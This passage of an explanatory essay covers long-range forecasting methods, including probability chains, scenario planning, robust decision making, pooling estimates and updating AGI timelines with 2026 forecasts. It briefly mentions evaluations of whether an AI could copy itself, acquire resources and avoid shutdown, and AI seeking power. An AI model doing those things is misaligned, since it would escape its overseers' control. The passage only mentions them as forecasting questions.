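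Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the gap for 2100 stayed so wide. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun getting attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

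The groups also don't expect events to settle the matter soon. Rosenberg and colleagues had them look for questions due to be answered by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The concerned participants said their views would depend mostly on how research on controlling AI turned out, while the sceptics said they would need to see AI actually seek power or help create lethal technology.

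The researchers connect the dispute to broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. If this explanation is right, improving a multi-step argument like Carlsmith's may persuade only people who already trust such arguments.

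*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, had only 22 participants, so it is a weak guide to the next millennium. Karger cautions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of this sort. The two groups' medians may also be similar only because both found a thousand years too long to think about and settled on a moderate number.

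### What these methods can bound

Chains and persistence rates work for an outcome that someone can state in advance and that either holds or doesn't. An outcome can't be more likely than the least likely step it requires, so a forecaster who is confident that one necessary step has at most a 5% chance should give the outcome no more than 5%, even if she knows nothing about the other steps. Similarly, if comparable effects have ended at a rate of 0.5% a year, and she has no reason to think this one is more durable, she should give it no more than a 61% chance of lasting a century.

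Persistence is harder to apply when an action doesn't put the world into a lasting state. One of Tarsney's examples is an action that speeds up a trend, such as economic growth. If a discovery comes ten years early, people at every later date may be better off than they would have been, but a forecaster has no single condition to track. Tarsney also imagines a society whose moral values drift up or down at random. An improvement today raises their expected quality at every later date, but after enough random steps nobody could detect its effect in the values the society actually had. To estimate such effects, a forecaster needs a model of the trend.

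A persistent effect can also change from good to bad. A monitoring system that prevents a catastrophe in 2060 might help a dictator stay in power in 2160. The persistence formula would give the system a positive value on both dates, because v has only one sign. A forecaster can give v a different value for each period, but then she has to forecast the politics of 2160, which she was trying to avoid.

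Neither method helps with effects that nobody has thought of. In 1460, an observer of the new printing presses might have estimated the chance that they would spread across Europe and still be in use a century later. But to forecast the Reformation, she would have had to imagine a religious movement spread by cheap pamphlets before she could divide it into steps and give each a probability.

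## Writing scenarios and testing plans against them

Planners write several scenarios and ask how a decision would turn out in each, because they can do this without a credible probability for any of them. An observer in 1460, for example, could not have given a credible probability for the Reformation, but she could have asked what a bishop should do if cheap printing let his critics reach everyone who could read.

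Planning without probabilities makes sense when informed people's estimates differ enough to support opposite decisions and no evidence favours one estimate over another. Suppose one group gives a disaster a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%, as experts and superforecasters did for human extinction caused by AI. If this disaster would cost $100 billion and a $1 billion measure would prevent it, the measure is worth buying only if the chance is above 1%, so the groups disagree about whether to buy it. If the measure cost $100 million, both groups would buy it without having to agree on the probability.

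Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the search for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems like climate change. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he adds that predictions can undermine trust when both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised.

### From a decision to a set of stories

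Herman Kahn, who was right about roughly 45% of the 100 innovations he listed as likely, began writing scenarios for the US military at RAND in the 1950s. He wrote them as if people in the future were describing their own time. Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, where it replaced planning for a single "official future". After the oil shock of 1973, other large companies copied Shell. By 1983, 68% of the large organisations in one survey were using alternative scenarios for long-range planning.

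The usual steps are:

1. Name the decision that the scenarios are meant to help with.
2. List the social, technological, environmental, economic and political forces that could affect how it turns out.
3. Separate what is already settled, such as the number of people now aged 20, from what is uncertain.
4. Choose the two or three uncertainties that matter most to the decision.
5. Write two to four stories that combine them in different ways, each explaining how the world got there. Shell's planners typically sketch seven to nine and reduce them to two or three.
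6. Ask how the decision turns out in each story, and list early signs that would show which one is coming closer.

At horizons beyond fifty years, the third step leaves little settled, so the stories have to diverge almost from the start. Shell has still written scenarios for 2100. In one, called Mountains, governments coordinate to solve global crises. In the other, called Oceans, markets play a larger role and power is less centralised.

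### AI and the economy in 2100

Suppose a medium-sized country is deciding how to finance pensions for children born in 2026, who will retire in the 2090s. It can keep taxing wages or build up a public fund that owns shares in companies around the world. It can predict the number of future pensioners fairly well, but two other important factors are hard to predict. One is how much paid work will be left for people, and the other is whether the profits from AI will be spread across many countries or go to a few companies abroad. Combining two possible outcomes for each factor gives four scenarios.

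| | Profits spread widely | Profits concentrated abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Most adults still have jobs** | AI resembles electricity. Wages rise with output, and a tax on them pays for decent pensions. | Output grows but wages barely do. The tax brings in little, while the fund gains from its foreign shares. |
| **Few adults have jobs** | Most people live on dividends from an early age. The tax collects almost nothing, and the fund could support everyone. | The country has few wages to tax and no AI companies of its own. The fund's foreign shares are its main source of income. |

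A fuller version of the last story in the table might begin in the 2030s, when office workers lose their jobs and the government borrows to pay pensions. By 2050 the country buys nearly all its AI services from companies in two other countries. When it tries to tax them, the companies threaten to withdraw the software that runs its hospitals. The pension fund still collects dividends from its shares in those companies, until one of the two governments bars them from paying dividends to foreigners.

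This story is useful even to people who don't believe it, because it shows that the fund depends on a foreign government's permission, which a forecast of average share returns would probably leave out. The ministry could respond by spreading the fund across more countries or by negotiating a treaty that protects its dividends.

The ministry also needs indicators, such as the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of AI profits earned in the two largest AI countries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends explicit triggers for reassessing plans, for example when AI has automated over half of AI research. But it warns against using such indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and crossed other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy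 much. People disagree about what reaching a threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to a review, with a date and a responsible official, and leave the response open.

The two-by-two format can mislead because its two uncertainties may be related. For example, companies that can replace nearly all workers may also capture nearly all profits. In that case, the world with few jobs and widely spread profits is much less likely than the other three, but the table gives it the same space. The format also leaves out everything that isn't on either axis, such as a major war.

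### What stories add and what they leave out

Scenarios are most useful for showing how developments combine. In the example, the fund can withstand either job losses or concentrated profits alone, but not both together with a hostile foreign government. Someone forecasting each development separately could easily miss this. Writing the story also reveals unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that people will earn wages.

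Scenarios can prepare an organisation for events it considers unlikely. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, says its planners looked for ways energy prices might fall. European governments were limiting Soviet gas to 35% of their market, which helped keep prices high enough for expensive new wells to be profitable. The planners imagined the Soviet economy failing, a reformer such as Gorbachev taking over, and the limit disappearing. They didn't think this very likely, but Shell drilled fewer expensive wells and put more money into cutting extraction costs.

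That story comes from a former member of the team. Most evidence that scenario planning works consists of accounts like this from insiders, mostly at Shell. Companies that adopt the method may also have already been better at planning. In the early 1980s Arie de Geus, who headed planning at Shell, had his team examine how the company used its scenarios. They found that when scenarios failed to influence strategy, the main cause was how managers made decisions afterwards, not the scenarios themselves.

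Scenarios lack probabilities, which is their most obvious omission. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, because every detail has to be right. Planners who avoid stating probabilities often roughly judge them anyway, because a common rule is to choose scenarios whose probabilities are at least of the same order of magnitude.

Scenario writers also can't include technologies they haven't imagined, and they tend to keep the institutions they know. All four pension stories include a national government that still pays pensions in the 2090s. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, so a planner at the time who assumed the set of countries wouldn't change would have been badly wrong within a few decades.

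### When stories inflate probabilities

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports tests of scenario exercises on political experts. He gave them sets of possible outcomes for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. Exactly one outcome in each set had to happen, so the probabilities they assigned should have added up to 100%. After they imagined in detail how the different outcomes could come about, the totals rose well above 100%. A detailed story made an outcome seem more likely, and people raised its probability without lowering the others enough to compensate.

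The effect was stronger in people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate contradictions, than in hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their willingness to consider other possibilities became a weakness when an exercise led them to take too many seriously.

Suppose a forecaster gives Canada a 70% chance of staying as it is, a 15% chance of granting Quebec more autonomy, a 10% chance of a negotiated split and a 5% chance of a hostile one. After writing a story for each outcome, she changes these to 65%, 35%, 25% and 15%, which add up to 140%. Scaling them to total 100% leaves 46% for no change. If Canada stays as it is, her squared error on that outcome is 0.29 instead of 0.09.

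Scenario planners reply that they aren't trying to predict anything. Managers usually give too much weight to a comfortable continuation of the present, so some exaggeration in the other direction may help them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that plans for harder or inconvenient scenarios often work well in easier ones too.

The reply is reasonable if nobody infers probabilities from the stories. But an organisation with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each possibility, and if a scenario exercise has just made four of them seem likely, it may spread its money too thinly. Planners can reduce this risk by writing down their probabilities before the exercise and changing them afterwards only if they can point to a new fact or argument, not just a vivid story.

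### Whether climate scenarios need probabilities

Climate researchers have argued the longest about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios for 2100. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The next year, it used them to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

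Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that this range was of little use without probabilities. A government would prepare very differently for a 10% chance of 5.8°C than for a 0.1% chance. He argued that if experts declined to estimate them, people who knew less would, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely. He showed that combining the same kinds of scenarios and climate models in different ways gave quite different chances of passing a dangerous temperature.

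Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences are based on repeated measurement, but the 21st century can't be repeated and emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They argued that any probabilities would therefore be subjective, and might lead governments to ignore scenarios that experts wrongly thought unlikely.

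Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, also in 2001, treated the scenarios as equally likely and got a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. That range depends on how many scenarios of each kind the modelling teams wrote, so ten more coal-heavy scenarios would have raised it although nothing in the world had changed. But readers want a narrower range than 1.4 to 5.8°C, and someone will calculate one even if the scenarios are published without probabilities.

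As Schneider argued, leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from assuming them. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that no data could settle which probabilities to use, but the same is true of most forecasts for 2100. If forecasters state a subjective probability and their argument for it, critics can at least try to correct them.

In practice, their view prevailed. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which climate researchers developed in the 2010s, describe five ways society could change by 2100. They have no probabilities either. Researchers arranged them by how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. They combine each pathway with different levels of warming to study how much damage a given temperature would do in a rich world or a poor one. The figures below are approximate and come from the OECD's original projections.

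| Pathway | What happens | Income per person in 2100 (2010 = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Countries cooperate and consume less | 8 | 2.4% |
| SSP2 | Past trends continue | 6 | 2.0% |
| SSP3 | Nationalism and conflict slow development | 2 | 0.9% |
| SSP4 | An educated elite prospers and others fall behind | 4 | 1.5% |
| SSP5 | Fossil fuels support rapid development | 14 | 3.0% |

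The pathways come without likelihoods by convention, not because an argument settled the question. Many researchers later called the path with the highest emissions "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020 because they thought that path increasingly unlikely, and they asked scenario developers to assign likelihoods. Researchers at Resources for the Future needed to average over possible futures to estimate the social cost of carbon, so they produced their own probabilities for economic growth and population.

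None of the pathways really allows for transformative AI. They differ in how fast technology progresses, but none includes machines that replace most human labour. A reader could attribute the growth in SSP5 to AI, or the powerful elite in SSP4 to ownership of AI, but the growth rates would still be ordinary. If the economy grew by 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and population stayed constant, income per person would reach the SSP5 level about ten years after growth took off. The pathways also leave out global catastrophes. A researcher who uses them for 2100 therefore assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that AI will neither transform the economy nor destroy it.

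### Stories about the year 3000

A few writers have tried writing scenarios for a thousand years ahead. In 1999 and 2000, the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers that normally looks 25 and 50 years ahead, wrote six stories about the year 3000. *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012), which presents the stories, says there is "no pretense" of describing what will actually happen and that the aim is to draw attention to present developments that could affect humanity's survival.

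The network asked a panel to rate 19 factors from 1 to 5 for plausibility, importance and how much policy or money could affect them, then multiplied each factor's three average scores. The relationship between people and the environment came first with about 70 points out of a possible 125, just ahead of human genetics. Nanotechnology came fourth and communication between species last. Panelists also described how each factor might develop over 100, 500 and 1,000 years, including unexpected consequences. Two authors turned these answers into stories and revised them after a second round of comments.

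Theodore Gordon, who also took part in the nuclear waste panels, wrote the scenario about robots. By 2200 there are about 100 million of them, and in 2235 their users link most of them wirelessly so that they share what they learn. People become a lower caste. From about 2500, religious commandos spend three generations destroying the robots' ability to reproduce, and by 3000 nearly everyone is part machine. The story combines technology, religion and status in a way that a list of forecasts would not. It also shows how hard it is to imagine the pace of change, since carmakers were sending software wirelessly to entire fleets within two decades of its writing.

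Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist who took part in similar seminars for the Foundation for the Future, describes three dangers of looking so far ahead. People's hidden values shape their scenarios, so the future they call probable is often the one they prefer. They also return to current problems, and they draw their solutions from recent discoveries, such as those in genetics. The Millennium Project's ratings fit his description well, since the panel gave them while scientists were finishing the first draft of the human genome.

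In *Humanity 3000*, Inayatullah (2012) compares methods for looking 500 to 1,000 years ahead. He recommends combining several methods, studying the past as far back as one looks ahead, and looking for changes in what people count as knowledge. He uses no quantitative studies and acknowledges that his approach remains within Western ways of thinking.

Following Inayatullah's advice in the year 1000 would have meant studying history back to about the year 1. He says elsewhere that nobody then could have predicted the rise of the West, and that China or the Islamic world looked far more likely to dominate. His method may therefore produce better questions, but we have no reason to expect accurate forecasts from it. He defends thousand-year thinking mainly because it helps people ask what matters most. The Millennium Project was cautious about even this benefit and said it remained to be seen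 whether the process would expand any futurist's mind.

### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Four or six scenarios are too few to show where a plan fails. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed using computers to examine a vast number of plausible futures instead. They ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests across those futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They call a plan robust if it does reasonably well in most of them. Their main example is sustainable development over the coming century.

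Robust decision making starts with a few candidate plans and a simple model of how the world responds to them. Analysts test each plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions and record how well it does. They then look for the conditions in which the best plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and repeat the tests. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this method with using models to describe a single best-estimate future.

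One measure of failure is regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The table uses invented incomes for the pension example. Each cell shows a pensioner's yearly income in the 2090s, in thousands of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Jobs remain, profits spread | Jobs remain, profits concentrated | Few jobs, profits spread | Few jobs, profits concentrated | Largest regret |
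|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 60 (0) | 35 (15) | 10 (80) | 10 (0) | 80 |
| Share fund | 45 (15) | 50 (0) | 90 (0) | 5 (5) | 15 |
| Tax, switching to the fund if wages' share of income falls | 59 (1) | 45 (5) | 78 (12) | 9 (1) | 12 |

In the third column, the tax on wages yields 10 when the fund would have yielded 90, so its regret is 80. A planner who wants to minimise her largest regret would rank the plan that switches first, the fund second and the tax last. The plan that switches gives up a little in every future because the government starts the fund late, but it never does much worse than the alternatives. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, also favour policies with built-in adjustments, such as a "safety valve" that keeps cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from becoming too expensive.

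A more cautious planner might compare only the worst outcomes. She would choose the tax, because it never pays less than $10,000 a year, while the fund can pay as little as $5,000. She would give up $80,000 a year in one future to gain $5,000 a year in another. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that this worst-case rule is often too conservative.

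The planner can bring probabilities back in at the end of the analysis. Suppose the planner gives each of the futures with concentrated profits a 10% chance. On average, the tax pays more than the fund only if the future with few jobs and widely spread profits has less than about a 12% chance. People who disagree about whether that future has a 20% or a 60% chance can therefore still agree to choose the fund.

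*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines the two approaches differently. It averages over uncertain numbers within each climate-economy model, but uses regret to compare policies across model structures, because researchers disagree about how likely each structure is to be right. As its title indicates, allowing for this disagreement favours faster emissions cuts.

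A real analysis would include far more than four futures. Suppose the ministry tests the share fund against 10,000 combinations of growth, job losses, share returns and foreign laws, and the fund fails to pay an adequate pension in 1,500 of them. A search program then looks for simple conditions that most of the failures share. It might find 1,200 of them among the 1,600 runs in which two countries earn over 70% of AI profits and restrict foreign shareholders before 2060. Runs that meet both conditions would then include 80% of the failures, and the fund would fail in three-quarters of them, compared with fewer than 4% of the other runs. The ministry could write up that scenario as a story and watch for restrictions on foreign shareholders.

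The 15% failure rate depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so it is not a probability. They could have doubled it by including more runs with hostile foreign laws. Critics object that the choice of test scenarios is arbitrary. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* accepts that the objection is justified, but argues that there are methods for choosing relevant scenarios and that concentrating on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. Analysts still have to judge which scenarios are plausible, which is a cruder way of estimating their probability.

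A plan's regret also depends on which other plans are in the table. Suppose a new plan pays $100,000 a year in the scenario with few jobs and concentrated profits, and nothing in the other three. Hardly anyone would adopt it. But adding it raises the fund's largest regret to 95 and the tax's to 90, so the tax now ranks ahead of the fund, although neither has changed. Analysts should check whether their preferred plan still ranks first when they remove options that nobody would choose.

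Running the model more times can't reveal a technology that the model leaves out. At horizons beyond fifty years, robust decision making is therefore most useful for choosing what to do in the next decade or so, with regular reviews.

### Scenarios and robustness in AI policy

So far, work on AI has used written scenarios more than computer simulations. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) announces a study of eight scenarios for how AGI might change relations between countries. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies the idea of deep uncertainty to regulation. It argues that governments should be able to act early and scale up their response, that rules should adapt quickly, and that risk thresholds should allow for the behaviour of complex systems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's work on robust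 decision making and a British study that applied the method to state support for nuclear power.

The project proposal *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* calls for the full method, and its author knows of nobody using it for AI governance. The proposal compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a game of Othello by predicting the opponent's most likely moves, which fails as soon as the opponent plays something else. A better approach is to test a rule, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, in billions of simulated games and find out when it loses.

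The proposal's example is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips. The effect on AI would depend on the kind of attack, what happens to the factories, what the US government has prepared, how other governments respond, and who gains bargaining power. Even with only three possibilities each, these five factors produce 243 combinations, too many to write up as stories. A think tank could instead test its policies on tens of thousands of simulated futures and prepare responses for those in which the policies fail.

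The author also describes several ways this could go wrong. If many think tanks used the same model, they would share its blind spots and might all fail together, though the author thinks this risk is worth taking. AI companies could use a public model to anticipate what safety groups would do. Where governments keep developments secret, the warning signs might appear only when it was already time to act. Nobody has yet tested whether think tanks would have the time or money to use such a model.

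*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches similar advice without running a model. It recommends investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. These include government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. But strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI arrives soon, and delaying help for displaced workers makes sense only if it arrives late. The study also presents the case against preparing too much, which is that the threat of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any spending.

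The study's list is sensible for governments planning the next few decades, but the test behind it is incomplete. The study mostly assumes that AI investment and progress will continue. It says that a long stagnation would change the outlook substantially, but it doesn't develop that scenario. Anyone planning for dates after 2076 would have to add it, because a long stagnation is one of the main reasons transformative AI might still not have arrived by then.

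## Combining the estimates and revising them

A forecaster who uses several methods may get different probabilities for the same event. Suppose she wants the chance of AGI by 2076. A base rate with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 12%, a panel of experts gives 60%, and a model of computation gives 95%. (The last two figures are invented, but real ones differ as much.) To decide how large a pension fund to build, she needs either a single figure or some idea of how much the choice of figure matters.

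### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The simple average of the three is 56%. The main alternative is to average their log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 60% chance means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The natural logarithms of the three odds are −1.99, 0.41 and 2.94. Their average is 0.45, which converts back to a probability of 61%.

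Averaging log odds gives more influence to confident estimates. If the model of computation gave 99.9% instead of 95%, the simple average would rise by less than two points, to 57%, but the log-odds figure would rise from 61% to 85%. An estimate of exactly 100% would make the pooled figure 100% whatever the other methods gave. This sensitivity to confident estimates is dangerous when the confidence comes from a formula, as Roodman's near-certainty about infinite output did.

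One advantage of averaging log odds is that if new evidence doubles the odds in all three estimates, the forecaster gets the same answer whether she pools them before or after updating. Simple averages lack this advantage, but they are the right choice when the methods are rival models and only one can be correct. If each of the three has a one-in-three chance of being the correct model, the chance of AGI by 2076 is the simple average of their estimates.

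Simple averages of probabilities also keep a timeline consistent. Suppose one person gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and another gives 10% and 80%. Both give a 90% chance of arrival by 2100. Averaging their log odds gives 40% for each period, which adds up to 80%, but 90% for arrival by 2100. Simple averages give 45% for each period, which adds up to the correct 90%. A forecaster who wants a whole distribution should therefore average probabilities, and use log odds as a check on single dates.

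### The weight of the slowest method

Weighting the three estimates equally gives a 44% chance that AGI comes after 2076 or never. Two-thirds of that comes from the base rate. The table shows how the chance changes if the forecaster gives the base rate a different weight and divides the rest equally between the panel and the model.

| Weight on the base rate | Chance of AGI after 2076 or never | Share of that chance due to the base rate |
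|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0% |
| 10% | 29% | 30% |
| 33% | 44% | 66% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |

The base rate matters even more when the panel's and the model's estimates move earlier. If the panel's figure rises to 90% and the model's to 99%, equal weights still leave 33% for after 2076, and 29 of those 33 points come from the base rate. For someone planning beyond fifty years, deciding whether the base rate deserves a third of the weight or a tenth is then more important than deciding whether the model's median should be 2030 or 2035.

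Davidson intended his base rate as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at AI systems, which is a good reason to give it little weight now. But giving it no weight means assuming that the panel and the model can't both be badly wrong in the same direction.

### Methods that share assumptions

Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models of computation could easily be wrong together, because the people behind them read one another's results and look at the same benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND guide drafted mainly by language models, calls these methods "independent" and therefore treats their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal.

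If n methods are equally reliable and the correlation between any two methods' errors is ρ, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent methods would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three methods with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent methods, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than one method alone.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how such correlations arise. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The update extrapolated the length of tasks AI can do, the revenue of AI companies, and "uplift", or how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo, who directs the group, took this as some reason for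 more confidence, since the methods were independent.

However, he had guessed the inputs for all three, and all three fed into one model of how AI progresses. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views. One of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his inputs for the full version.

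Kokotajlo's uplift estimate also depended on his colleagues' opinions. He assumed that AI already made programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The uplift, measured as the multiple minus 1, must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he used 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher thought growth was slower. The longer doubling time moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2027 to May 2028. Deferring to people who may know better is sensible, but anyone who then averages his forecast with Lifland's counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

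A forecaster can look for overlap between methods by listing each method's main inputs and asking which single mistake would change several results at once. Methods that share such an input should share one weight. Task length, revenue and uplift would then count as one extrapolation of recent progress rather than three separate pieces of evidence against the base rate.

### When nothing happens

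Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. If 2050 passes without it, the 60% is gone, and only half of the remaining 40% lies before 2100. Her new probability for 2100 is:

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

Her median has moved from before 2050 to 2100. She could keep the 80% for the remaining fifty years only if she had some reason to think AGI had become more likely per year.

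A single uneventful year should change the forecast very little. Spreading the 60% over 24 years at a constant yearly risk gives 3.7% a year, so one year without AGI lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 79%.

The weight each method deserves also changes as time passes without the event. Suppose the base rate gave a 6% chance of AGI by 2050, the panel 40% and the model 90%. Their chances of no AGI by then were 94%, 60% and 10%. If the methods started with equal weights and AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, their new weights are proportional to those chances, or 57%, 37% and 6%. The pooled chance of AGI by 2076 falls from 56% to 19%. A forecaster who averaged the probabilities can skip calculating the new weights, because applying the formula above to the averaged timeline gives the same 19%.

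By 2050 she would know much more than just that AGI had not arrived. An estimate of 19% would be too low if machines could already do 95% of all work, and might be too high if progress had stopped in 2031.

A year of disappointing progress can also make a forecast less certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if AI turned out to be further off than expected, its forecast might become less certain because the probability would spread over more years in the late tail. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. If it hasn't arrived by January 2030, the chance that it takes until after October 2070 rises from 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, he should respond more by questioning his method than by moving his dates.

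### Choosing indicators in advance

Waiting until 2050 is a slow way to learn, so a forecaster should also choose indicators that would change her forecast sooner. As with milestones used for scoring, she should write down in advance when she will check each indicator and how much each possible result would change her forecast.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive after 2076 or never. A prolonged slowdown in the growth of computation would make that more likely, so she watches whether the computation used in the largest training run grows less than 1.5-fold a year between 2030 and 2035. She gives such slow growth a 50% chance if AGI will arrive after 2076 or never, and a 20% chance if it will arrive sooner. If growth is that slow, she should raise her 30% to 52%. Otherwise, she should lower it to 21%.

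She expects to see the slowdown with a probability of 29%, so her average forecast after the check is 0.29 × 52% + 0.71 × 21%, which is 30% again. In general, a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts expected after new evidence, so someone who expects next year's news to make her forecast earlier on average should make it earlier today. The median date for HLMI has moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey since the first, which could be a run of surprises but could also mean that researchers update too slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says that many forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 should have done so months before.

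The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a good example of a forecast with indicators because it included dated predictions for many measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. A development that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or 32 months at 75%.

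The grade depends partly on how the scores are averaged. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group also dropped some older predictions from its August evaluation. Anyone copying the method should decide in advance how to combine the indicators and when to drop one.

The group also runs a yearly survey that asks people to forecast several indicators. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the 2025 round were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. A forecaster who tracked only one of these measures could have concluded that progress was on schedule, ahead of schedule or behind schedule, depending on the measure.

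### An indicator that moved many forecasts

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in previous years. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had given a figure that high less than a 4% chance.

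They revised the model by filtering it. A model with uncertain inputs produces thousands of simulated futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. (A company would prefer such a system to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.)

Filtering is a sensible way to revise a model that is basically right. But if fewer than one in 25 simulations reached the observed value, the ones that remain are the model's extreme cases, and the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

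How far one report should move a forecast also depends on how reliable its measurement is. Suppose a rival model had given METR's estimate a 40% chance of coming out this high, and the forecaster's own model had given it 4%. If the measurement is reliable, the odds should shift tenfold towards the rival. But if there was also a 25% chance that the estimate would come out this high regardless of which model is right, the probabilities become 55% and 28%, and the odds should shift only about twofold.

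Outsiders can't easily judge which is closer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence because competitors could have used it. One of the company's co-founders agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

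Evidence from other companies favours slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR did its study, so Naam's report and METR's could both be right. A forecaster who relied entirely on either report would be using data from only one or two companies.

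### AI dates in late 2026

The table gives dates from the main sources. Portfolio reports the survey's medians. The chance of a date after 2076 comes from the published percentiles, where available.

| Source | What has to happen | Median | Chance of a date after 2076 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Over 20% in the 2023 survey |
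| Same survey | FAOL: the same for every occupation | 2098 | Over 50% |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 2057 (2050 if it comes before 2100) | About 32% |
| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Same | 2047 if it comes before 2100 | At least 20% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four fixed tests | October 2032 | – |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (three authors) | Under 10% for each author |
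| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | – |

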